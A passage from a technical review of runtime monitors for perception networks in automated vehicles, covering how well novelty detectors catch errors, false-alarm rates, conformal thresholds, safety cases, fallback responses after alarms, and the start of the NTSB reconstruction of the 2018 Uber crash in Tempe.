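Using a learned output in the safety layer could bring back the common-cause problem. The group proves that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if lane detection works correctly and is independent of obstacle detection. If both fail, the new version is at least as likely to cause an accident as Perception Simplex. In the experiment, both outputs came from the same end-to-end network and the same sensor data. The group counts them as independent because neither output feeds into the other, but an unfamiliar scene could corrupt both. A network that misses the overturned lorry might also misplace the lane markings around it, and the safety layer would then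 treat the lorry as an obstacle in the next lane.

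## Do alarms for unfamiliar input catch the network's mistakes?

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it stops the network's wrong outputs, rather than by how well it separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The software that plans the car's path needs correct outputs whether or not the scene is familiar.

The inputs a network handles correctly (its model scope) differ from those covered by its training distribution, so even a flawless novelty detector can discard good outputs and let mistakes through. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives an example of a needless alarm. A robot's network learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and becomes very uncertain under a black ceiling, although the colour has nothing to do with the obstacles.

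### What a perfect novelty detector misses

Guérin and colleagues used three sets of small images as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained only new classes, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the familiar test images, and three were copies altered by attacks designed to fool the network. They tested the 27 pairings on two architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 cases.

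The researchers first simulated a perfect novelty detector, which nobody can build in practice, by using the test labels to reject exactly the unfamiliar images. With new classes, its median error recall, the share of the network's mistakes that it rejected, was below 0.93. In most of these cases, it missed more than 7% of the mistakes because they were on familiar images. Recall was lower still for the altered copies and the attacks.

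The value of 0.93 depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose that a share u of the images shows unknown classes, on which the network is always wrong, and that the network also errs on a share e of the familiar images. The perfect detector then catches

u / [u + e(1 − u)]

of all mistakes. If e is 7.5% and half the images are unfamiliar, it catches 93%. If only one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it catches 1.3%. Unknown objects are rare on most roads, so a perfect novelty detector would probably miss most of a driving network's mistakes, although many of those would be minor, such as a few wrong pixels along a kerb.

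With covariate shift, the perfect detector also rejects correct outputs, as it did with the brightened photographs. It would catch 88% of the mistakes on a test with equal numbers of ordinary images and images brightened until accuracy fell to 55%.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: softmax and energy scores (each with and without ReAct's cap), a Mahalanobis score, and the box method from *Outside the Box*. The monitors ranked differently at catching the network's errors than at detecting novelty. The box method clearly had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out at detecting novelty. ReAct's cap also helped most clearly with catching errors. A developer who chose a monitor from novelty results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

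They also found that building the monitor without misclassified training images raised the box method's average error recall from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. Developers normally use all the training images, including those the network gets wrong. One ResNet misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these few outliers can make the boxes much larger.

None of the images showed a driving scene, and each had a single label, so the network's answer was either right or wrong. A street scene contains many objects, and a segmentation network almost always gets some pixels wrong, so developers have to decide which mistakes matter before they can apply the same criterion to a car. The box method needs no threshold, but for each of the other five monitors the comparison used the threshold that worked best on the labelled test images, which a carmaker could not do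 for situations it has not recorded.

### Why novelty still matters

Counting a network's errors requires images with known answers, and a labelled test set can't include situations that nobody has photographed, such as a lorry overturned in an unusual position. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues point out in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that inputs have no labels once a system is in use, so a monitor has to track a substitute for correctness. Alarms for unfamiliar input use unfamiliarity as that substitute.

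One proposal is to test a monitor for unfamiliar input by checking whether it flags artificially altered images, which is easier than measuring the network's accuracy on every plausible input. The results of Guérin and colleagues show that a monitor could pass this test and still miss many of the network's errors. They recommend including unfamiliar images in the test but scoring the monitor on how well its alarms match the network's errors. This is a sensible compromise, though the result still depends on which unfamiliar images the developers collect.

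The result also depends on the kinds of difficult input in the test. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) compared 16 monitors on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Besides unfamiliar, invalid and deliberately altered images, they generated ambiguous ones, such as a digit that could be either of two numbers. The monitors that were best at detecting ambiguous images did worse on the other kinds, and vice versa. On the road, a monitor may therefore catch an ambiguous input, such as a distant shape that could be a cyclist or a pedestrian, but miss an unfamiliar one, such as a bear, or the reverse.

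### Safety gain and its cost

Dario and colleagues measure the benefit and cost of a monitor with three quantities, which they adapted from earlier work by Guérin and others. For a test set of n images:

- safety gain = (images where the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the output) / n
- residual hazard = (images where the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the output) / n
- availability cost = (images where the network is right and the monitor rejects the output) / n.

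Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. If a network is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and the monitor rejects 12 of those 20 and 8 that the network got right, the safety gain is 12%, the residual hazard is 8% and the availability cost is 8%.

They applied these measures to a YOLOv5 detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The 2,212 test images were computer-generated and showed 79 runways that were not in the training data. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. A correct box had to overlap the labelled runway with an IoU of at least 70%. The ODD, OOD and model-scope monitors ran in series, and the model-scope monitor used boxes built from the logits of correct detections.

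The last column of the table is calculated from their results and gives the share of rejected images on which the detector was wrong.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
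| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the mistakes, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the mistakes. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out wrong outputs. The ODD monitor has a separate purpose, since an operator may need to keep the system within its approved conditions even when the network is right.

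In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues added brightness, blur, fog or noise to the test images at three levels of severity. The table shows five of the 15 combinations.

| Corruption | Error rate without a monitor | OOD monitor: gain / cost | Model-scope monitor: gain / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% / 31.1% | 5.0% / 7.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
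| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% / 67.9% | 3.9% / 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |

The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor caught every mistake under noise because it rejected nearly every image. With light noise, the detector was still right on 68% of the images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. With heavy noise, the model-scope monitor caught only 6% of the mistakes, because it relies on signals from the detector, which the noise had also disturbed. This is good evidence for keeping a monitor that checks only the input, even though it is poor at identifying individual errors.

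Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. This rate is harder to accept for a car in a foggy region. They conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

### Monitors that learn from recorded failures

To catch mistakes, developers can train a monitor directly on past mistakes. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, survey monitors that detect errors in a car's perception, a task they call introspection. Some methods rely on confidence, inconsistent outputs or stored records, and resemble the families described earlier. Others, called performance-based methods, estimate how accurate the network is on the current input.

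To build these estimators, developers usually run the perception network on labelled images, record where it goes wrong, and train a second network to predict those errors. One monitor uses an object detector's internal features to predict whether the detector's average precision on the current image will fall below a set level. A later version uses several consecutive frames. Another monitor is designed to find traffic signs that the detector has missed. For segmentation, a second network can mark each pixel's label as probably right or wrong.

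In one method, a robot records how well its perception worked at each location and drives itself only where its perception was reliable. Looking up a record takes little computation, but roadworks or bad weather can make it misleading. A robotaxi that repeats the same streets could use this method more easily than a private car that travels anywhere.

Yatbaz and colleagues warn that a second network takes computing power from the main one, and that few of the studies report how much. Most monitors also give only a yes-or-no answer, without identifying the type of error. More fundamentally, a monitor trained on past failures learns what those failures have in common. It may detect the low sun that often hides pedestrians, but it has no examples of a kind of failure that has never occurred.

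Christopher Kuhn and colleagues in Munich applied the idea to the whole car. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) counts each disengagement as a failure, whether the automated system hands control to the safety driver or the driver takes it. The predictor learns from recordings of the seconds before a disengagement and from recordings of successful driving. It does not use the internal signals of the car's software.

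Kuhn trained separate predictors on three kinds of data. The predictor using the car's movements, including speed, steering angle and acceleration, was 78.8% accurate, the one using the planned path was 79.6% accurate, and the one using camera images was 85.1% accurate. Combining all three raised accuracy to 89.1%. Seven seconds before a disengagement, the combined predictor still detected over 86% of failures, with a false-positive rate below 15%.

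*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) describes a failure predictor that averages the probabilities estimated from camera images and from the car's movements. The researchers tested it on 14 hours of automated driving recorded by BMW. The image predictor was good at recognising generally difficult scenes, such as crowded junctions, several seconds before a failure. The movement data revealed sudden braking or swerving just before the failure.

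Disengagements are convenient labels because test drivers produce them anyway, but they record mistakes imperfectly. Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement would have led to a crash. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have handled the situation safely, and a mistake that nobody notices is recorded as successful driving. A service without safety drivers would need another source of labels.

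The 15% false-positive rate is also high for continuous use. A predictor that makes a decision every ten seconds would raise about 54 false alarms per hour. If the car has one disengagement per hour, only about one alarm in 64 would precede one.

### When real cases are rare

The problem is worse for a monitor that checks every camera frame. At 10 frames per second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 5% produces 1,800 false alarms an hour. Suppose that one frame in 100,000 is truly unfamiliar and that the monitor catches 95% of those. If u is the share of unfamiliar frames, d the share of them detected and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

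ud / [ud + (1 − u)f].

With these numbers, it is 0.019%, or about one alarm in 5,300. The next table shows how far the false-alarm rate would have to fall for a typical alarm to be informative.

| False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 360 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 49% |

An FPR95 of 5% would be excellent in most published tests, but it is far too high for a monitor that acts on single frames.

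Counting false alarms by frame exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a strange shadow may trigger twenty in a row that the car can treat as one. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts events rather than frames. It tests monitors that predict when a driving network's planned path would lead to a collision. The paper's own monitor detected 34% to 54% of collision episodes, depending on the driving network, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds.

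These rates are still too high for a passenger car, and the test could not show whether the monitor would work at lower ones. The test's validation data contained 50 minutes of driving, which is too little to measure a rate of one false alarm per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per hour would take about three hours of driving, even if it raised none in that time. Showing a rate below one per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours.

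How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one costs. If a true alarm avoids harm worth B and a false alarm costs C, the monitor is worth using only while

f < udB / [(1 − u)C].

In the example with one unfamiliar frame in 100,000, if a true alarm does 1,000 times as much good as a false one does harm, the monitor is worth using at a false-alarm rate of up to 0.95%. If the ratio is only 100, the limit is 0.095%. Slowing slightly for a false alarm does far less harm than making an emergency stop, so the same monitor could be worth using to trigger a slowdown but not a stop.

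*RESCUE* (2026) makes this kind of calculation for robots, taking into account how often tasks fail, how long they take and when the alarms come. For one robot-control model, the monitor detected 88% of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25%, well above the break-even rate of 1.01%. For another model, the false-alarm rate was 7.04% and the break-even rate 0.45%. Using either monitor to interrupt the robot therefore did more harm than good. Both false-alarm rates were also higher than the 5% for which the researchers had set the threshold.

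### Thresholds and what guarantees assume

Developers usually set the threshold from scores on familiar images. Conformal prediction, which Dario and colleagues list among the uncertainty methods, can turn this into a guarantee. Suppose a higher score means a less familiar image. Developers compute the scores of n familiar images that they did not use for training, sort them, and take as the threshold the score in position

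k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counted from the lowest, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. If n is 999 and α is 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. A new familiar image is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores, so its chance of landing above the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

The guarantee assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the others, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails when the weather changes or the car enters a new city. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so a 1% rate overall could mean 0.1% on dry roads and 9% in rain if a tenth of the images show rain. Very low rates need a lot of data. A limit of 0.001% requires at least 99,999 images, and consecutive video frames are too alike to count separately.

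Conformal prediction does not guarantee how many unfamiliar objects the monitor will detect. Developers could instead calibrate the monitor on recorded mistakes to guarantee that it catches 95% of future ones, but the guarantee holds only if future mistakes are exchangeable with the recorded ones. Another version of conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. This does not help with a bear if none of the network's labels is correct for it.

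Filtering out alarms that don't persist for several frames can reduce false alarms. At 10 frames per second, if each frame has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, requiring three in a row reduces false alarms from 1,800 per hour to about 4.5. This delays the alarm by only 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 6 metres. But independence is a poor assumption for video, because an unusual shop front or a dirty lens can produce a false alarm in every frame, which the filter would not remove. The filter could also miss a real hazard that is visible for only a frame or two before another vehicle hides it.

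A per-frame rate can also be a poor guide to a whole journey. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which deals with language models, defines false-alarm risk as the chance of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. If each frame has an independent false-alarm rate f, the risk over T frames is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

Over a ten-minute drive with 6,000 frames, a rate of 0.1% per frame gives a 99.8% chance of at least one false alarm.

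Some monitors directly limit the risk of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes one for functions meant to prove that a controlled system stays safe. As long as the function's safety condition holds, the chance of an alarm at any time in an episode is at most α. Monitors of this kind usually keep a running score that starts at 1 and multiply it at each step by a number that reflects the new evidence. In normal operation, this number must average no more than 1, whatever happened before. The chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so a monitor with α = 1% raises an alarm at 100. If each strange frame doubled the score, seven in a row would take it from 1 to 128 and trigger the alarm.

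A multiplier that meets this condition is hard to find for street scenes. Developers would have to estimate it from recorded driving, and a harmless change, such as a newly resurfaced road, could push the average above 1. As with conformal thresholds, the limit applies only to false alarms, not to how quickly the monitor would react to an unknown object.

### What a safety case may claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* criticises researchers who treat a detector's recall or accuracy as a measure of safety, because whether an input is familiar does not determine whether it is safe. It adds that a system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%.

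In the runway experiment, the three monitors reduced undetected wrong outputs from 20.2% to 10.5% on 2,212 computer-generated images, but they also rejected 39% of the correct outputs. A safety case could cite this result together with the test conditions. The result does not show how often an aircraft would receive a wrong runway position during a landing, because the experiment scored each image separately and did not include the rest of the aircraft's systems.

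Developers also need enough recorded mistakes to support a claim about detection. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 99% of a certain kind of mistake, they need 299 independent examples, and the monitor has to catch them all. Several hundred frames of the same pedestrian would not be enough, because the frames are not independent. Developers would need a separate set for each kind of mistake, such as pedestrians missed in glare or cargo mistaken for road, because a high average detection rate could hide a low rate for one kind.

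There is no set of recorded mistakes to count for objects that nobody has anticipated. Results on held-out types of object, as in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, can support the claim that the monitor responds to more than its training examples, but cannot establish a detection rate for everything a car might meet. Estimating the remaining risk would also require knowing how often unfamiliar situations occur, which the review describes as a further challenge.

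A safety case can limit its claim to the ODD, but then something has to detect when the car leaves it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) builds a safety case for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. It uses safety gain to evaluate a perception monitor and assumes that a separate monitor detects any exit from the ODD. This assumption is reasonable if the ODD's limits concern speed or location, which the car can measure. It is much harder to justify if the limits exclude unusual objects, because perception monitors have not yet solved the problem of detecting them.

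The evidence applies only to the network the developers tested. Retraining changes which inputs the network gets wrong and can shift the monitor's scores, so the developers have to set the threshold and count the mistakes again. While the cars are in service, they also have to keep the safety case up to date by recording situations that contradict its assumptions. The monitor's alarms are not enough for this, because its most serious failures occur when the network makes a mistake and the monitor raises no alarm. To find those failures, developers have to examine crashes, near misses and a sample of ordinary driving in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

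## What should the car do after an alarm?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends that developers deploying a system plan what it will do immediately after an alert, how to assess the alert's impact and how to fix the cause. A car's possible responses range from discounting one doubtful measurement to stopping. Stronger responses protect better against an unknown object but disturb traffic more. The car also keeps moving while it carries them out.

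### How far ahead the alarm has to come

The table assumes that an unknown object lies still in the lane and the car cannot steer around it. It uses the stopping distance from Perception Simplex, vL + v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed, a is its deceleration and L is a delay of 0.5 seconds for detecting the object, deciding to stop and applying the brakes. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) takes 8 m/s² as the hardest braking a passenger car can manage on a dry road. Braking at 4 m/s² represents a slippery road or a gentler stop.

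| Speed | Distance before braking | Total at 8 m/s² | Total at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 7 m | 19 m | 31 m |
| 110 km/h | 15 m | 74 m | 132 m |

In town, the monitor has to raise the alarm by the time a 30-centimetre box is 19 metres away. At that distance the box is clearly visible, about 32 pixels wide for a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. At 132 metres it is fewer than 5 pixels wide, smaller than any object that ISSU scores.

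A late alarm can still reduce the harm. If the car is travelling at 110 km/h and the monitor flags the box only 50 metres ahead, hard braking cuts the speed at impact to about 70 km/h, which removes roughly 60% of the car's kinetic energy.

### Discounting an output and slowing down

The mildest response is to give a doubtful output less weight and rely on other sensors. The planning software can do this within a frame or two, but it has to know which output is doubtful, and the other sensors must not have the same problem. The main danger is that the car discards a correct detection, such as that of a pedestrian in an odd costume. A cautious rule would let an alarm cancel the conclusion that a lane is free, but never the conclusion that something is in it.

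In *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Li and Wang (2023) apply the idea to the software that predicts where other road users will go. They train a prediction network, freeze it, and then train a second network to estimate how many metres off the predicted position will be at each half-second step of a three-second prediction. A planner could pass a cyclist normally if the estimate is 0.3 metres and leave much more room if it is 2 metres. The estimate covers only road users that the car has already found, so it would not help with a lorry that the perception network missed.

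Slowing down works even if the car doesn't know what the object is. A car braking gently at 3 m/s² slows from 50 to 30 km/h in about two seconds, which cuts its shortest stopping distance from 19 metres to less than 9. This requires working brakes and a car that can still perceive the lane well enough to stay in it. A driver following too closely may hit a car that slows for no visible reason, and on a motorway a large difference in speed is dangerous. The car can widen its margins only if there is free space, since moving away from an object on the right brings it closer to traffic on the left.

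A person can also tell the car to be careful. In one case study in *Vision and Language* (2026), constraints that people wrote in ordinary language made a motion planner more conservative when the right action was unclear from the scene.

### Asking a person for help

A remote operator can look at the camera images and advise the car or, with a fast enough connection, steer it, but needs time to understand the scene first. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers can be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simple scenarios. In 20 seconds, a car travels 278 metres at 50 km/h and 611 metres at 110 km/h. Ships and cars differ, but a robotaxi cannot wait for an operator before braking for an object in its lane. Remote help is better suited to deciding how to proceed after the car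 has slowed or stopped.

Remote assistance also depends on a working data connection and a free operator. Christensen and colleagues cite a controlled study in which operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one. Unfamiliar situations can overload operators by affecting many vehicles at once. Suppose a flood stops 50 cars, five operators are on duty and each car needs two minutes of an operator's time. The last cars wait 18 minutes for an operator, even if five operators are more than enough on a normal day.

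Handing over to a person in the car needs no data connection but requires someone in the driver's seat who is awake and able to drive. If the car gives that person ten seconds to take over, it travels 306 metres at 110 km/h. A late handover can be worse than none. Two seconds before reaching the overturned lorry, the car is 61 metres away, less than the 74 metres it needs to stop. To stop in time, the person would have to understand the scene and brake harder than the car can. The car should therefore start braking when it requests the handover and continue until the person takes control.

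### Stopping safely or carrying on with less

If nobody can take over, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Braking from 110 km/h at 3 m/s² takes ten seconds and 156 metres, but leaves the car in a live lane. A lay-by one kilometre ahead is a safer place to stop, but driving there at 60 km/h means relying for a minute on the perception system that has just raised an alarm.

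A stopped car can also block other traffic. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* relays a driver's account of waiting 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection before calling the police. A similar obstruction could delay an ambulance. On a level crossing or a flooding street, stopping may put the passengers in more danger than driving on.

Fail-safe design brings a machine to a harmless state as soon as the machine detects a problem. This works well when such a state is always available. Many ships can hold their position while they wait for an operator, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway has no such option. Fail-operational design keeps the machine running with reduced function until it can stop somewhere suitable. A car designed this way needs enough backup braking, steering, electrical power, computing and perception to reach the hard shoulder after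 any one of them fails.

Engineers can back up hardware with duplicates, but the backup for an unfamiliar scene has to rely less on understanding the scene than the main network does. For example, the car could follow its lane slowly while a geometric detector checks for obstacles, as in Perception Simplex. An unfamiliar scene doesn't damage the brakes or steering, so the car can often continue for a short distance if it has another way to detect where the road is clear.

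### Planning when models disagree

Instead of waiting for an alarm and then switching to a fallback, a planner can take the network's uncertainty into account in every decision. An early example comes from Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*. They trained an ensemble of networks on recordings of expert driving. Each network k estimates how likely an expert would be to follow a plan y in a scene x, written q_k(y | x). Their most cautious planner chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest:

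y* = arg max_y min_k log q_k(y | x).

The full method also rewards plans that end near the destination. The invented scores below rate three plans for the overturned lorry. A score closer to zero means an expert would be more likely to choose that plan.

| Plan | Network A | Network B | Network C | Lowest score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | −1 | −9 | −2 | −9 | 12.7 |
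| Pass on the right | −8 | −1 | −3 | −8 | 8.7 |
| Brake behind the lorry | −3 | −4 | −3 | −4 | 0.2 |

A planner using only network A would pass on the left, and one using only network B would pass on the right. The cautious planner brakes, because no network gives braking a poor score. The variance of a plan's scores across the networks measures their disagreement, so it can also trigger an alarm.

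Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one town of the CARLA driving simulator and tested them on road layouts that town did not have. The table shows how often the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Highest score in the ensemble | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
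| Lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Caution clearly helped, but even the best planner failed on 58% of the roundabout runs. Caution also works only if at least one network gives the dangerous plan a low score, which is doubtful if all the networks have the same gap in their training data.

For each method, the researchers also examined 50 scenes that led to crashes and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The variance was a useful warning sign, but the score from a single network was not. Four seconds is enough time for a car to stop, even from 110 km/h, but it is short for a handover.

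In another version, the car asks a human driver for help when the variance is too high and learns from the driver's response. The simulator's autopilot stood in for the human driver. The success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but Filos and colleagues warn that this kind of learning needs many examples and can erase earlier skills.

### Preparing slow reasoning in advance

Later researchers turned to vision-language models, which process images and text and are trained on far more varied material than a driving dataset contains. Such a model may recognise that a burning lorry is dangerous even if the car's own detector cannot, but it can take several seconds to respond.

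FORTRESS, the system in Ganai, Sinha and colleagues' *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), deals with the delay by running the slow steps before any alarm. A vision-language model finds places that match a general description of a refuge, such as "vacant road shoulders" for a car or empty flat roofs for a drone. Another model lists possible dangers, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". In drone hardware tests, the query for refuges took 5.8 seconds on average and the query for dangers between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model.

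FORTRESS then converts each danger and many descriptions of safe scenes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For each danger, it sets a distance threshold that nearly all the safe descriptions exceed. After an alarm, it treats a place as unsafe if the description of what is nearby is within the threshold distance of any danger. In one example, it classed a ladder as safe but a person on a ladder as unsafe. This check took 0.011 seconds, and planning a path to a stored refuge took another 1.28 seconds.

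The planner succeeded in more than 90% of simulated drone landings on roofs. The evidence for cars comes only from artificial text descriptions. With the best of the methods for converting text to numbers, FORTRESS recognised 83% of the dangerous descriptions and 98% of the safe ones. The language model o4-mini, when asked directly, recognised 88% of the dangerous descriptions but only 85% of the safe ones, and took 2.7 seconds.

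Refuges would also be harder to keep up to date at high speed. At 110 km/h, the car travels 178 metres in the 5.8 seconds the model takes to return a refuge, and may already have passed it. The car travels another 39 metres in the 1.3 seconds after the alarm, so it would have to start braking before the path is ready. Ganai and colleagues note that FORTRESS handles only stationary goals and leave merging into a lane of moving traffic to future work.

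Christensen and colleagues limit the model's freedom further. Their ship software draws a few numbered paths over clear water on the camera image. The vision-language model picks one or holds the ship's position, and a human operator can override it at any time. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds retained most of the scene understanding of slower models. A car could use a similar list of approved manoeuvres, but it would need a safe default for those 10 seconds, because even at 50 km/h it would travel 139 metres in that time.

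Some newer driving systems run a language model continuously. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) pairs slow reasoning with a faster controller, which is trained with random delays so that it learns to cope with outdated information. *RT-VLA* (2026) shows why delay also matters in ordinary traffic. In its example of leaving a parking space, many cars passed before a slower model found a way to merge.

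### Recognising a hazard without braking for it

A vision-language-action model produces the car's path itself. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) found that such models that reason in text did better than standard driving networks on rare scenarios, but their overall performance was still limited. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) describes a model trained to notice early signs of danger. When an SUV ahead braked, the trained model inferred a possible hidden hazard and recommended slowing down, whereas the original version kept its speed. The trained model still often missed such signs.

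Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether recognising an obstacle leads to braking. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, where a vehicle travelling at 5 to 40 km/h would hit the object within 0.5 to 2 seconds if it drove on. They compared each model's path with and without the object. At 40 km/h, a car travels 22 metres in two seconds but can stop in less than 8 metres by braking hard, so many of the collisions were avoidable.

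Six models reacted weakly to pedestrians. Even in the best case, when a pedestrian stood two seconds ahead, 62% of the paths from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 were unsafe. For four other models, making a pedestrian visible raised the share of safe paths by at most about two percentage points.

The two Alpamayo models output their reasoning as text, which makes the failure easier to trace. With a pedestrian in the way, the text usually mentioned the pedestrian and included a plan to slow or stop, but the path mostly did not slow the car enough. Both models still collided in most scenes when the text was replaced with an instruction to stop immediately. Recognition was also a problem with a stationary car, which the text described as stationary in only 33% of cases for one model and 24% for the other.

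A short retraining helped a third model, ReCogDrive. Theodoridis and colleagues trained it on scenes edited to include an object, paired with paths that stopped before the object. To keep it from braking at any sign of editing, they also included scenes with the same objects beside the path. After retraining, adding an object to a scene raised the share of safe paths by 41 points, compared with 0.5 before. For animals, which were absent from the retraining, the increase was 28 points. Performance in normal driving barely changed.

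They changed only the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path, so the rest of the network probably already represented the blocked lane. They argue that unusual scenes are endless but require only a few responses, and that developers can train emergency braking directly. This is a promising way to handle unfamiliar scenes, though the test covers only one planning step and mostly three kinds of obstacle.

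### Hazards that a narrow task leaves out

A language model used as a monitor may also fail to mention a hazard because its instructions concern something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this with written scenes, 36 about driving and 64 about radiology. Each scene contained what the model had to assess, such as the vehicle ahead or a lung nodule, and an unrelated danger, such as a child entering the road or a collapsed lung. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic received each scene with three different instructions. The table gives the range across the models.

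| Instruction | Driving hazards reported | Radiology hazards reported |
|---|---|---|
| Report everything important | about 100% | about 100% |
| Report on the vehicle or nodule | 58–97% | 8–53% |
| Report only the vehicle or nodule and nothing else | 8–33% | 0% |

The models could recognise the hazards, since they reported nearly all of them when asked openly. The last row is weaker evidence of a defect because the models did what they were told. The middle row matters more for a car, because a developer could easily ask a model to track the vehicle ahead without meaning it to ignore a child. Shin attributes the smaller effect in driving to the hazards being easier to see. Models might more often fail to report a less obvious hazard, such as a cable across the road, but the study did not test this.

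Larger or newer models did not reliably solve the problem. In a further radiology test, GPT-5 omitted the danger in every valid answer to a narrow instruction, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases. Developers would therefore have to test each model they plan to use. The driving scenes were all described in text, so the rates may differ for camera images.

These results favour giving the car a separate monitor that is asked an open question, such as whether anything in the scene could make the planned path unsafe. The model that follows the route or tracks the vehicle ahead should not be the only one used to detect hazards, and developers should not assume the road is clear because that model reports none. They can measure the problem by running a model on the same scenes with its normal instruction and with an open one, then counting the hazards it reports only with the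 open one.

Shin tried a similar remedy on 24 radiology scenes. A second model, given the original description and the first model's report, found every omitted danger but also raised false alerts on 3 of 24 scenes without one. At that rate, a check every ten seconds would produce about 45 false alerts an hour, too many to justify more than a slight slowdown. The Alpamayo results suggest connecting such a monitor to a fixed braking rule, since a driving model may not stop even after a clear warning.

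## What do failures on public roads show?

Crash investigations and recall filings cover situations that no researcher selected, though in less detail than an experiment. They can help distinguish three kinds of failure. The first is a recognition failure, in which the car does not identify an object or a sign. The second is a missed meaning, in which the car identifies the things in a scene but not what they require, for example when it detects every cone but not the lane closure. The third is a mishandled doubt, in which the software correctly registers that something may be wrong but the car responds badly. A better detector of unfamiliar objects would help mainly with recognition failures.

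Neither investigators nor Waymo blamed broken hardware for the cases below. In the terms of ISO 21448, they are functional insufficiencies.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

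| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
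| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
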